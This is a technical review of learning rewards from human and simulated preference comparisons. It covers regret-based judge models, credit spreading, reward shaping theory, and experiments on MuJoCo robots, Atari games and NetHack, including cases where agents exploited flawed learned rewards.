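Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast-moving car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

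Regret also distinguishes two clips from the first section, a step left from position 8 and a step right from position 2. Both have a partial return of zero, so the partial-return model predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred. When the goal is worth 1, their regrets are 0.171 and 0, so the regret model predicts a preference for the step right, but only 54% of the time. If the goal were worth 10, it would predict that preference 85% of the time.

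The two models agree when moves are deterministic, both segments start in the same state, and both run to the end of the attempt. With the ten-move limit, a regret judge would rate any two complete failed attempts in the corridor equally, as a simulated judge does. Regret helps when segments stop early, because the judge then considers what the agent could still achieve from where it stopped.

Regret also removes the need for the noise that Wang and colleagues relied on to reconstruct rewards. Knox and colleagues show this with a choice between a safe option and a gamble, like the one in the previous section. A judge who consistently prefers lower regret will prefer both outcomes of the gamble to the safe option if the gamble is worth taking, and will prefer the safe option to both outcomes if it isn't.

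Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons are always enough to identify the full set of best policies. Only segments made up entirely of best moves have zero regret, so the top-ranked segments show which moves are best. The proof works because the judge already knows the solution to the task and conveys it through the comparisons.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by training online workers on a delivery game and asking each for 40 to 50 comparisons. In the game, a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid, losing money for each step, and gains $50 for arriving or loses $50 for hitting a sheep. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing.

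The regret model predicts clearly better than partial return, but neither predicts well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means it gave the actual answer a probability of about 57% (a geometric average), compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The participants had learned the game's rewards and practised on the same map, so they knew far more than someone judging clips of an unfamiliar robot. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that partial return is still attractive because it makes a reward function simpler to learn.

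The choice of model mattered most when comparisons were scarce. Knox and colleagues split the human data into parts and learned a reward from each. With parts of roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers collected some of the comparisons in a second round, solely to help the partial-return model. Without them, it had produced policies worse than moving at random.

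### Using a learned advantage as a reward

When fitting the reward model, most systems assume that judges compare segments by partial return. A sequel, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), works out what happens if the judges actually use regret. The training procedure fits a number to each move so that the sums over segments predict the judgements. The loss function does not require these numbers to be rewards. If the judgements follow regret, the best-fitting numbers are the optimal advantages, up to an added constant.

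The system then trains a policy on these advantages as if they were rewards. This does no harm if the advantages are exact. No advantage is above zero, so no policy can achieve a return above zero. Every state has at least one action with zero advantage, so the best policies always choose such actions and achieve a return of zero. These are also the best policies for the original task. The discount factor no longer matters, because every reward under these policies is zero.

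A learned advantage contains errors, and the argument fails if the best action in some state gets a number other than zero. The undetermined constant makes this likely. Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 to every move in the corridor. A step right from position 5 earns 0.1 and the step back from 6 earns −0.039, so each round trip gains 0.06. An agent that doesn't discount will never finish, because it can collect this gain forever. With a discount of 0.9, the agent will still head for the end unless the added constant exceeds 1/9.

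Adding a constant c to the reward for every move is equivalent to giving every state, including the end of the attempt, the potential c/(γ − 1), but the potential formula requires the end to have potential zero.

Knox and colleagues predicted that whether the mistake matters would depend on such loops. If the most rewarding loop has a positive total, an agent trained on the learned function should avoid ending its attempts, and if the total is negative, it should try to end them. The researchers ran 1,080 tests on 90 small grid worlds, using between 10 and 1,000 simulated comparisons based on regret. In each test, they compared training a policy on the learned function as a reward with directly choosing the action to which it assigns the highest number in each state. The two methods performed equally well in 1,005 tests. In 73 of the other 75, the difference went in the predicted direction.

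Including segments that continue after the attempt has ended, with steps that earn zero, partly fixes the problem. In 30 larger grid worlds, this brought the best action's number closer to zero, though not all the way. Without these segments, the learned function performed poorly as a reward. Subtracting the highest number in each state would remove the problem, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change the best policy if the judges were actually comparing partial return.

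Knox and colleagues argue that anyone who believes the regret model should skip reinforcement learning and choose the action with the highest learned score. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change that choice, and making it requires no further steps in the environment. Finding the highest score is easy with four possible moves, but it is a hard search problem for a language model, where they treat a complete response as one action. Developers often handle it by training the model to choose one token at a time, with no reward until the last, so the credit assignment problem remains.

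One of their experiments comes close to testing this claim. In 100 grid worlds, they trained agents by Q-learning on the true reward, on the exact advantage, and on an advantage learned from 100,000 simulated comparisons. The agents learned fastest from the exact advantage, then from the learned one, and slowest from the true reward. These worlds give a negative reward at every step, so sparse rewards can't explain why the true reward was slowest. But the simulated judge had access to the optimal policy, whereas the simulated judges used elsewhere sum rewards. The experiment shows that an advantage works well as a reward, and that a judge who knows the optimal policy can convey the advantage through comparisons. It doesn't show that comparisons are better when the judge knows only the reward.

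A learned advantage, like the food-collecting robot's reward model, can mislead the agent after someone moves a wall, but a reward for reaching the goal remains correct.

### Spreading credit over steps

A learned reward for every step is useful only if it covers steps that nobody has judged. In OpenAI's backflip experiment, the judged clips made up only about 1% of the agent's experience, and the reward model scored the rest. This explains how so few judgements can be enough to train an agent, but not why the learned reward would beat the environment reward, which also covers every step and needs no human judgements.

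To make a task easier to learn, the reward model must divide a segment's credit usefully among its moves. Suppose we know that a segment with three right moves and one left move is worth 2.25, and one with one right move and three left moves is worth 0.75. If every right move has the same value, and every left move does too, we have two equations with two unknowns. Solving them gives 0.75 for a right move and 0 for a left move.

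The calculation assumes, first, that the value of a segment is the sum of the values of its steps. This fails, for example, if picking up a key is worth something only when the agent later opens a door, unless the observations show whether the agent has the key. The calculation also assumes that what holds at the judged positions generalises to the others.

The second assumption matters most in the corridor. If the reward model has a separate number for each move at each position and is trained only on labels based on the environment reward, it can fit the labels perfectly by giving the final move a high number and all other moves the same lower one. This reproduces the sparse reward, up to scale and a constant, so the agent gains nothing. When a simulated judge adds up a sparse reward, any benefit must therefore come from the reward model fitting that reward imperfectly in a way that happens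 to help.

Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. If position 8 looks like position 9, some of the reward for the last move may spread to the move before it, which would make the goal easier to find. But this spread may not have the form of a potential. Suppose the network gives 1 for the last move, 0.3 for a step right from position 8, and 0 for everything else. With no time limit and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent at position 8 can get 1.20 by finishing, or 1.58 by moving back and forth between 8 and 9 forever. This is the same problem as in the football example. A more accurate reward model would be safer here, but it would give the agent less help in finding the goal.

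### Redistributing a known return

Systems can also divide credit among steps without comparisons, using the total reward of each attempt. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several ways to do this. The most direct trains a network to score each step so that the scores add up to the total, with squared error as the loss. A reward model trained on comparisons also scores each step and adds up the scores, but it uses a different loss. A simpler method divides the total equally among the steps. A third fits the total using random subsets of the steps, which takes less computation than using all of them but is less precise.

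*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) rewards each step by how much it changes a prediction of the trajectory's total reward. A recurrent network, which reads the trajectory step by step and keeps a memory of it, makes this prediction after every step. Any remaining error is corrected at the end, so the total reward stays the same and so do the best policies. If the predictions are exact, the expected future reward is always zero, and the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone.

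The result resembles the ideal potential, but the network predicts success under the agent's current policy rather than the best one. With the ten-move limit back in place, an agent that moves at random and happens to succeed had a 50% chance of success before its last move, so that move earns 0.5. The ninth move earns 0.25, the eighth 0.125, and the first only 0.002. Most of the credit still goes to the last few moves, and it will shift towards the start only as the policy improves. The network also needs some successes in its training data before it can predict them.

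On three artificial tasks with delayed rewards, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods, by a factor that appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. In one of these tasks, only the first two of 20 moves mattered, and the main reward arrived after the last move. RUDDER also beat potential-based shaping there. They attribute this to shaping keeping the original reward in place, which leaves part of the delay. That is true of most potentials, but using V* as the potential removes the delay too. In the corridor, subtracting the value of position 9 from the final reward of 1 leaves zero.

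The results on 52 Atari games are much less dramatic. RUDDER learned faster than its baseline, a standard policy gradient method, in 32 games and slower in 20. Its final score was higher in 29 and lower in 23, a split that chance could easily produce. Gains were clearer in four games, including Bowling, that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. They warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards aren't delayed, because training the extra network takes time and can introduce false rewards.

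Redistribution is the fairest baseline for a simulated judge. Like the judge's labels, it re-expresses the environment reward without adding human knowledge, but it keeps the totals, which comparisons partly discard. If a reward model trained on the judge's labels helps only because it spreads credit across steps, a network trained on the totals should help at least as much. Neither method can rank two failed attempts that have the same environment score, except by generalising from other attempts.

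### Rare rewards and late rewards

How much this spreading helps depends on whether learning is slow because reward arrives late or because good outcomes are rare. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separate the two causes in a model simple enough to solve with equations. An agent chooses a sequence of velocities and tries to finish at a target. Its return is a reward that depends only on where it finishes, minus a penalty for effort. The reward is high near the target and falls steeply with distance, following a bell curve.

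A narrower curve makes good outcomes rarer, which Vastola and Rajan call spatial sparsity. Dividing the attempt into more steps makes each action's contribution harder to identify, which they call temporal sparsity. The agent learns by a policy gradient method, and they analyze its average progress.

If the agent initially finishes far from the target, the time it needs to learn is roughly proportional to

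exp(d²/2) / d²

where d is the initial distance divided by the effective width of the target, which includes the agent's own random variation. Going from d = 4 to d = 6 makes learning take roughly 9,000 times as long. The time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent moves. It does not grow with the number of steps. What the late reward adds is a second phase, in which the agent already reaches the target and gradually straightens its path to save effort.

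The exponential dependence on distance disappears if the agent explores more widely while it is far away and narrows its exploration as it gets closer. With the best such schedule, learning time grows with the cube of the distance, so increasing the distance from 4 to 6 makes learning take only about three times as long. Learning time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Wider exploration helps because the agent hits the target more often, and in this model a learned reward would have to achieve the same thing. To do so, it must separate the outcomes that the current policy actually produces (that is, have enough reward variance) when the environment reward is nearly the same for all of them. Giving the agent a reward earlier would make little difference if it almost never receives that reward.

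Late rewards probably slow learning more than the model predicts. Vastola and Rajan assume so many attempts per update that random variation averages out, but that variation is a large part of why credit assignment is hard. Their agent also has separate parameters for each step and chooses its actions without seeing their effects. They acknowledge both simplifications and don't claim that the result holds in all environments. RUDDER's large gains on tasks with delayed rewards show that delay can make learning much slower for some algorithms.

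The two-step task from the previous section is consistent with the model, even though adding the two rewards together made learning exponentially slower. The total behaved like a sparse reward, and the slowdown came from how rarely the learner received it.

### How much shaping can save

Few proofs put a figure on the benefit of shaping. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) remarks on how little theory there is, and Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, supply one of the main results. They start from an approximate value function Ṽ that may be too low, but by no more than a known factor β:

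Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

Their algorithm modifies UCBVI, a standard algorithm that explores by giving rarely visited states a bonus. The modified version scales each bonus by Ṽ rather than adding Ṽ to the reward, so states with a low Ṽ attract less exploration. It also caps its estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s), so it soon rules out actions that can't be the best. If a region can be reached only through such an action, the agent stops going there.

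Gupta and colleagues measure cost as the total return lost over T attempts compared with acting perfectly. The main term in their bound is proportional to

HβṼₘₐₓ √(N × K × T)

where H is the length of an attempt, Ṽₘₐₓ is the highest value of Ṽ, K is the number of actions, and N counts only the states that Ṽ can't rule out. For ordinary UCBVI, N is the total number of states, and H takes the place of βṼₘₐₓ. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and Ṽ rules out one side, N falls by half. According to the bound, the agent then needs half as many attempts to bring its average loss down to a given level. The horizon factor can fall as well.

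In simulations, Ṽ was V* multiplied by random errors. Shaping helped a lot in a double corridor, where the goal was on one side of the start and exploring the other side wasted time. It helped less in a single corridor, where any exploration leads towards the goal. By this account, a judge's knowledge helps most when there are many wrong directions and the judge can rule them out early.

In these experiments, Ṽ came from the solution. In *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, Reboul and Halconruy (2025) instead learn Ṽ from recorded attempts, as separate upper and lower limits on each state's value. Their bound on the lost return depends on the gap between these limits, which narrows with more recordings. In small simulated tasks, their method lost much less return than UCBVI. However, the proof assumes that the policy that made the recordings had some chance of reaching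 every state, so some of the exploration has already been done.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) compares learned shaping with an exploration bonus in a task described by two lengths, n₁ and n₂. When both lengths are 10, an agent with neither aid needs at least 1,023 samples on average. An exploration bonus alone reduces this to 220, and adding learned shaping reduces it to at most 22. The system learns the shaping from the agent's own results, so with shaping alone the agent still takes exponentially long to reach its first success. After that, it finds the best policy immediately.

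## Experiments in games and simulated robots with human and simulated judges

The claim that comparisons can beat environment reward comes from the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues. They aimed to do nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning without showing the agent the environment reward, and on most of their fifteen tasks comparisons did about as well as that reward or worse. Three results were better: simulated comparisons slightly beat the environment reward on the robot tasks, training on human comparisons beat training on simulated ones for the Ant robot, and it also beat training on the game's score in Enduro.

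### The 2017 set-up

Eight of the tasks used robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In two the robot had to balance pendulums, and in one it had to move an arm to a target. In the other five, a simulated body (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah or Ant) had to travel to the right. The remaining seven tasks were the Atari games BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

For each task, the researchers trained agents on the environment reward, on comparisons from a simulated judge, and on comparisons from people. Most of these people were contractors who were new to the tasks and the algorithm. They read short instructions and took three to five seconds per comparison, for a total of half an hour to five hours per task.

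| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each clip | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Simulated comparisons per task | 350, 700 or 1,400 | 3,300 or 5,500 |
| Runs per curve, environment reward and simulated judge | 5 | 3 |
| Runs per curve, human judges | 1 | 1 |

(The paper's description of the Atari experiments repeats the robot figures for simulated comparisons, but its results refer to 3,300 and 5,500, so this looks like a slip.)

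The researchers also removed hints from the environments. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens, where an agent could have read its reward. The standard robot tasks end when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so they let attempts continue and added a penalty to the reward instead. They dropped the usual penalty for large torques because torque isn't visible in a video.

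### A small lead on dense rewards

Agents trained on 700 simulated comparisons did nearly as well on all eight robot tasks as agents trained on the environment reward, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons, they slightly outperformed the agents trained on the environment reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because the reward model gives positive values to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. Because the judge was simulated, the lead, if real, must come from the form of the learned reward or some other difference in training.

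Sparse reward can't be the reason. The robots' rewards depend on distances, positions and velocities, so they vary from the first attempt onwards.

It is also doubtful that the lead is real. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran TRPO, the policy gradient algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, ten times on the Cheetah task, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). A slight difference between two five-run averages on one robot is therefore weak evidence of a real lead. A consistent lead across eight robots would be stronger evidence, but Christiano and colleagues report no test of that.

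The two kinds of agent differed in more than their reward. Agents that learned from a reward model received an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied choices, because a changing reward calls for more exploration. The system also rescaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 1. Either change could help by itself. Henderson and colleagues found that multiplying the reward by a constant can greatly change the results of another algorithm, DDPG, and that the effect varies between tasks.

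In a more recent experiment of the same kind, by contrast, training on the environment reward worked better than training on comparisons. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a simulated walker with 1,000 simulated comparisons. The standard method scored 719 and their best variant 829, while training on the environment reward scored 931. The task and algorithm differ from those Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, but the gap is much larger than the one they described.

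One of the 2017 control experiments better isolates the effect of the form of feedback. Instead of comparing two clips, the program gave the total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict these totals by minimising squared error. Comparisons worked much better than totals on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the scale of the rewards, which varies so much that the totals are hard to predict. In the Atari games, where they limited each reward to between −1 and 1, neither method was consistently better.

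This result is an exception to the expectation from the previous section that a network trained on totals should help at least as much as one trained on comparisons. Discarding magnitudes can make a reward model easier to fit. But both agents in this experiment learned from a fitted reward model, so the result doesn't show that either would beat an agent trained directly on the environment reward.

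### Ant and the instruction to stand upright

On Ant, a single run with human judges clearly beat training with the simulated judge. The contractors' instructions explain this better than any general property of comparisons. The contractors were asked to judge first by whether the robot stood upright or, failing that, by how high its centre was, and to use speed to the right only to break ties. For Hopper and Walker, they were asked to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties.

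Christiano and colleagues conclude that the preference for standing upright was useful reward shaping. The environment reward already contained a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective. The advantage therefore came from knowledge the researchers had given the judges. Someone with that knowledge could also have tried a larger bonus in the environment reward, without human judges.

In an experiment in *LEMUR* (2026), two judges, both authors of the paper, compared clips of a Cheetah robot. One was told to prefer fast running and the other to prefer calm movement with little effort. Each gave 200 comparisons in under half an hour. The first judge's agent learned to run in long bounds, while the second judge's agent crouched and covered less ground. Instructions to judges are in effect part of the reward's design, and they can either help with the original task or replace it.

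### Enduro

Enduro provides the best support for the claim. The player steers a car and scores by overtaking others. An agent that acts at random seldom overtakes, so the reward is sparse at the start, although points come steadily once the agent drives well. Agents trained on the score or on simulated comparisons made little progress. The contractors tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers learned to play. Leike, Martic and Legg call that agent's results superhuman in *Learning through human feedback* (2017).

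This game resembles the corridor example in the first section, because a person can again see which failure came closer. With comparisons from the simulated judge, the same system still failed to learn the game, so the comparison format and the reward model were not enough on their own. The human judges added their knowledge of driving. There was only one run with human judges, but the difference between learning the game and not learning it is less likely to be due to the random seed than a slight lead on a robot task would be.

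However, the agent that the human judges beat was very weak. The 2017 Atari agents used a version of A3C, a policy gradient algorithm from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In that paper's tests, all three A3C agents scored about −82 on Enduro after training on the true score. DQN, an older algorithm that learns the value of each action, scored 476, and three improved versions scored between 1,217 and 2,077. Christiano and colleagues describe their Enduro result as comparable to DQN's. Switching to DQN would therefore have achieved about as much as the contractors' 5,500 comparisons, without taking any human time.

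With DQN, a simulated judge is enough for an agent to learn Enduro. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used an improved DQN and reached about 1,600 points with 6,800 simulated comparisons. They report a score of 0 for the earlier experiment with A3C and simulated comparisons. Human knowledge was valuable in 2017 because A3C explored this game badly, and DQN needed less of it because it explored better.

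If this is right, the human advantage should disappear when the agent doesn't have to explore. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao et al., 2024) provides a test because its agents learned from fixed recordings of play. On Enduro, agents scored practically the same whether they learned from the true score (197), 2,000 simulated comparisons (190) or 2,000 human comparisons (192).

### Games where comparisons did worse

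Agents trained on simulated comparisons did less well on the remaining Atari games. On BeamRider and Pong, they matched or came close to agents trained on the true score. On Seaquest and Qbert, they eventually came close but learned more slowly. On Breakout and Space Invaders, they never caught up. They reached about 20 points on Breakout, or 50 with enough comparisons, whereas A3C agents trained on the true score in the 2016 paper scored between 552 and 767, though under a different test procedure.

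Breakout gives a reward for every brick the ball breaks. Theory predicts that learning from comparisons will do worse than learning from environment reward on tasks with such frequent reward.

On most games, human judges did about as well as the simulated judge or slightly worse. Their comparisons often produced results similar to those from 40% fewer simulated comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shortfall, including mistakes, disagreements between contractors who worked on the same run, and uneven working hours that concentrated the comparisons in a few stages of training. On Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Leike and colleagues report that the system "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout.

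### How long the clips should be, and when to ask

Christiano and colleagues got much worse results on the robot tasks when the judge compared single steps instead of longer clips, even with the same number of comparisons, 700. The judge was simulated, so human confusion can't be the cause. Shorter segments help with credit assignment, as the first section explained, but a comparison of two single steps provides evidence about only two steps, rather than the dozens in a pair of longer clips.

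Human judges also needed time to understand what was happening in even the shortest clip. Beyond a certain clip length, the time they took to judge grew in proportion to the length. The researchers found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, and they aimed for the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun.

To choose which pairs of clips to show the judge, the 2017 system trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from the method and went back to random choice.

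The timing of the questions mattered more. In another control experiment, the judge answered all the questions at the start of training. As the agent improved, it reached situations unlike any in the judged clips, and the reward model had to extrapolate. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly.

### Pong and the form of the reward

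Pong produced the endless rallies, which are a failure, but it also provides the best evidence that a learned reward can help without a knowledgeable judge. Rahtz's independent reproduction of the 2017 system trained a Pong agent on simulated comparisons. The reward model seemed to predict a small positive reward each time the agent hit the ball, although the game rewards the agent only for winning the point. Since hitting the ball usually comes before scoring, a reward model could spread credit to earlier steps in this way.

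Other results fit this account. In experiments on recorded play, Yuan and colleagues' Pong agents scored 14.5 when trained with the true score, 18.5 with simulated comparisons and 18.6 with human ones. If simulated and human judges help equally, the judge's knowledge does not explain the improvement over the true score. Ibarz and colleagues also report 19 points with a learned reward and 11 with the true score.

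The gain is small, though, and depends on the algorithm. The three improved versions of DQN in the 2016 paper scored about 19 on Pong when trained on the true score, so the game's own reward is enough to train a good agent. In the 2017 experiments, agents trained on simulated comparisons only matched or came close to agents trained on the true score. Nobody in these studies tested whether a reward for hitting the ball caused the higher score.

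Such a reward also has the defect described in the previous section, that the agent can keep collecting it. If each hit earns reward and the reward model undervalues winning the point, the agent's best strategy is to rally forever. Leike and colleagues say their Pong agent found that continuing the rally was better than winning or losing the point. The same error that makes early learning easier can therefore produce a worse final policy, unless later comparisons correct it.

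### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues started from two weaknesses of comparisons. An agent that explores at random produces similar clips, so the judge has little to choose between. Comparisons also provide little information for the time they take, an estimated few hundred bits per hour. They assume 750 comparisons an hour and found that their contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. At those error rates, each comparison provides at most 0.5 to 0.7 bits, so an hour yields at most about 400 to 540 bits, which is consistent with the estimate. Repeated information reduces this further.

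They therefore added a few recorded games by an expert player. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings, then trained on a reward model while judges compared its clips. In some experiments, the system also created comparisons automatically by marking the expert's clips as better than the agent's early ones. The nine games were six from the 2017 study and three that are notoriously hard to explore (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye).

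Without demonstrations, comparisons from a simulated judge led to no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and on Hero additional comparisons did not help. Rewards in the first two games are so rare that many pairs of clips contain no reward and end in a tie. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards make learning from comparisons harder, which is the opposite of what the popular explanation implies for a simulated judge.

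Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They made results worse on Enduro, where the agent soon played better than the expert.

The researchers also compared their agents with agents that had the same demonstrations but trained on the true score. In this experiment, the learned reward came from 6,800 simulated comparisons plus the automatic ones.

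| Game | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Training on the true score worked better on seven of the nine games. On Private Eye, the learned reward did better only because automatic comparisons put the expert's knowledge into the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found that without the automatic comparisons, ordinary ones seriously damaged performance on that game.

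Ibarz and colleagues qualify the results in their table, arguing that the comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's experience and that an agent that saw the true score on only 1% of its steps would do very badly. This is a fair defence of comparisons as a way to teach, with little feedback, a task that has no reward, but the claim under test is about tasks that already have one.

Comparisons record which trajectory is better but not by how much, and this hurt performance in Seaquest. The player controls a submarine that must surface for air, and earns a large reward for bringing rescued divers up with it. The agent never learned to surface and kept shooting enemies until its air ran out. The penalty for ending the game was too small to discourage this, and the comparisons didn't capture how much more the divers were worth than the enemies.

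Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model makes a game easier to learn. They took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents from scratch. A well-shaped reward should have given these agents an advantage over those that had trained while the reward model was still changing, but they were never significantly better. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they were much worse, because they found behaviour that the reward model overvalued. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, an early example of the over-optimisation that later studies measured. The researchers saw lasting exploits of this kind only when the comparisons had stopped.

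### When human shaping misleads the agent

Ibarz and colleagues also tested OpenAI's explanation that human judges provide helpful shaping. They used human judges on all nine games, in single runs with demonstrations. Human judges led to better results than the simulated judge only on Beamrider, where the researchers suspect helpful shaping. Results were similar on most games, and clearly worse with human judges on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

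The contractors tried to shape the reward. In Pong and Breakout, they valued hitting the ball above scoring points. The agent then found that dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death. The agent became passive, because staying put was the safest way to avoid dying. Ordinary mistakes also hurt performance. Error rates of 5% to 10% made little difference in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

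The researchers had expected people to be most useful in games that are hard to explore. The judges did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising, but these preferences created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent could keep collecting reward by repeating a useless action. A preference for progress is safe in Enduro because passing more cars is both the next step and the final goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, a judge who rewards one stage of the route also has to keep the agent from staying there.

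### Human and simulated judges in later studies

Later comparisons of human and simulated judges mostly use fixed recordings, so researchers can reuse one set of answers. Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 people with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics, showed them worked examples, and discarded the answers of those who did badly on test questions. With the most reliable of three learning algorithms and a standard reward model, the average scores on a scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert) were as follows.

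| Tasks | Environment reward | Simulated judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Mazes | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

The mazes are the most relevant test because an agent in them earns a reward only for reaching the goal. All three methods scored about the same in them. When an agent learns from recordings instead of exploring, sparse reward alone doesn't give comparisons an advantage. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found little difference between judges. Average scores over seven sets of recordings were 78.6 with simulated judges and 75.5 with human judges.

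Yuan and colleagues also trained agents with another algorithm, CQL, on expert recordings of a robot hand using a pen, a door and a hammer. Agents trained on the environment reward scored about 0, while those trained on human or simulated comparisons scored over 100. But the first algorithm also scored over 100 on all three tasks with the environment reward. As on Enduro, the learned reward beat a baseline that had failed for a separate reason. Simulated comparisons did just as well as human ones, so this time the judge's knowledge can't explain the gap. A difference in the scale of the rewards might, but the experiment did not test this.

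In a few cases, human comparisons produced better agents than simulated ones. Agents trained on recorded Breakout games scored 33.5 with human comparisons, 3.0 with simulated ones and 79.9 with the true score. On a left turn in simulated traffic, agents succeeded 70% of the time with human comparisons, 52% with simulated ones and 53% with a hand-written reward that combined eight factors. In the other two traffic tasks, the hand-written reward worked better than human comparisons. Success in the traffic tasks is separate from the reward used for training, so a person who prefers successful driving can correct a reward that measures it badly.

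Merk and colleagues measured how far a person's judgement can differ from such a reward. One of the researchers wrote a reward function for a drone performing vertical loops, then judged 1,000 pairs of clips. Excluding ties, the researcher's choices agreed with the reward function only 60.7% of the time. The team attributes the disagreement to the reward function, which they say can't capture smoothness or timing as an observer sees them. But the researcher didn't judge the same pairs twice, so part of the disagreement could be inconsistency, and some of what the function measures is hard to see in a video. The agent trained on these judgements still learned the loops and flew them on a real drone.

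In a case like this, scoring both agents by the environment reward puts the human judge at a disadvantage, because the human was teaching a somewhat different task. The simulated judge never has this problem, which helps explain why it often matches or beats human judges in these experiments.

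## Later control experiments: language-model judges, uninformative rewards and sparse labels

In Enduro and on the Ant robot, agents seemed to benefit from what the human judges knew, but the researchers did not vary that knowledge. Varying it is easier when the judge is a language model, because researchers can replace the model with a smaller one or change its instructions. A language model can also answer hundreds of thousands of questions.

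### NetHack with a language model as the judge

NetHack is a dungeon game with randomly generated levels and hundreds of monster types. Winning takes tens of thousands of moves or more. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a four-stage process to train agents to play the game.

1. They trained ten agents on the game's score for a billion steps each, and saved 100 episodes from each agent every 100 million steps. They kept the observations but not the actions or rewards.
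2. NetHack displays a short message on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." A language model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, read pairs of these messages and picked the better one or neither.
3. They fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model reads only the message on the screen.
4. They trained new agents on the reward model's output, either alone or added to the game's own reward.

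Each message describes one event, so the judge compares single moments rather than trajectories or segments, and the reward model doesn't have to divide credit among the steps of a segment. Motif can therefore show whether a judge's knowledge helps, but not whether comparing trajectories helps.

Agents trained on the learned reward alone scored higher than agents trained on the game score itself, and agents trained on both scored higher still. The score rises fairly often during play, so sparse reward doesn't explain this. Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent trained on the score hurried down the dungeon, where new levels and gold earn points but the monsters are more dangerous. The agent trained on the learned reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Many of the messages with the highest learned reward described events that lead to something else, such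 as a door opening, so the agent received reward before the benefit arrived, as it would with a good potential.

The learned reward doesn't have the form of a potential, though, so an agent might collect it repeatedly, as in the endless Pong rallies. To discourage this, the researchers divided the reward for a message by N^β, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. If β is 1, ten appearances earn 2.9 times as much as one, instead of ten times. This division also works as an exploration bonus, because new messages earn more than repeated ones. The agents trained on the score had no such bonus, so the main comparison changes both the source of the reward and the exploration bonus. Other novelty bonuses did little to raise the score, but they measured novelty differently.

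The researchers also tested tasks with sparse rewards, where the agent earned 50 for reaching a certain place and nothing otherwise. When the goal was the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on this reward never succeeded, even with a standard novelty bonus. Agents trained on the learned reward alone made significant progress, and adding the task's own reward helped further. On the easiest task, reaching the second level, agents learned faster with the learned reward but reached a higher final success rate with the novelty bonus.

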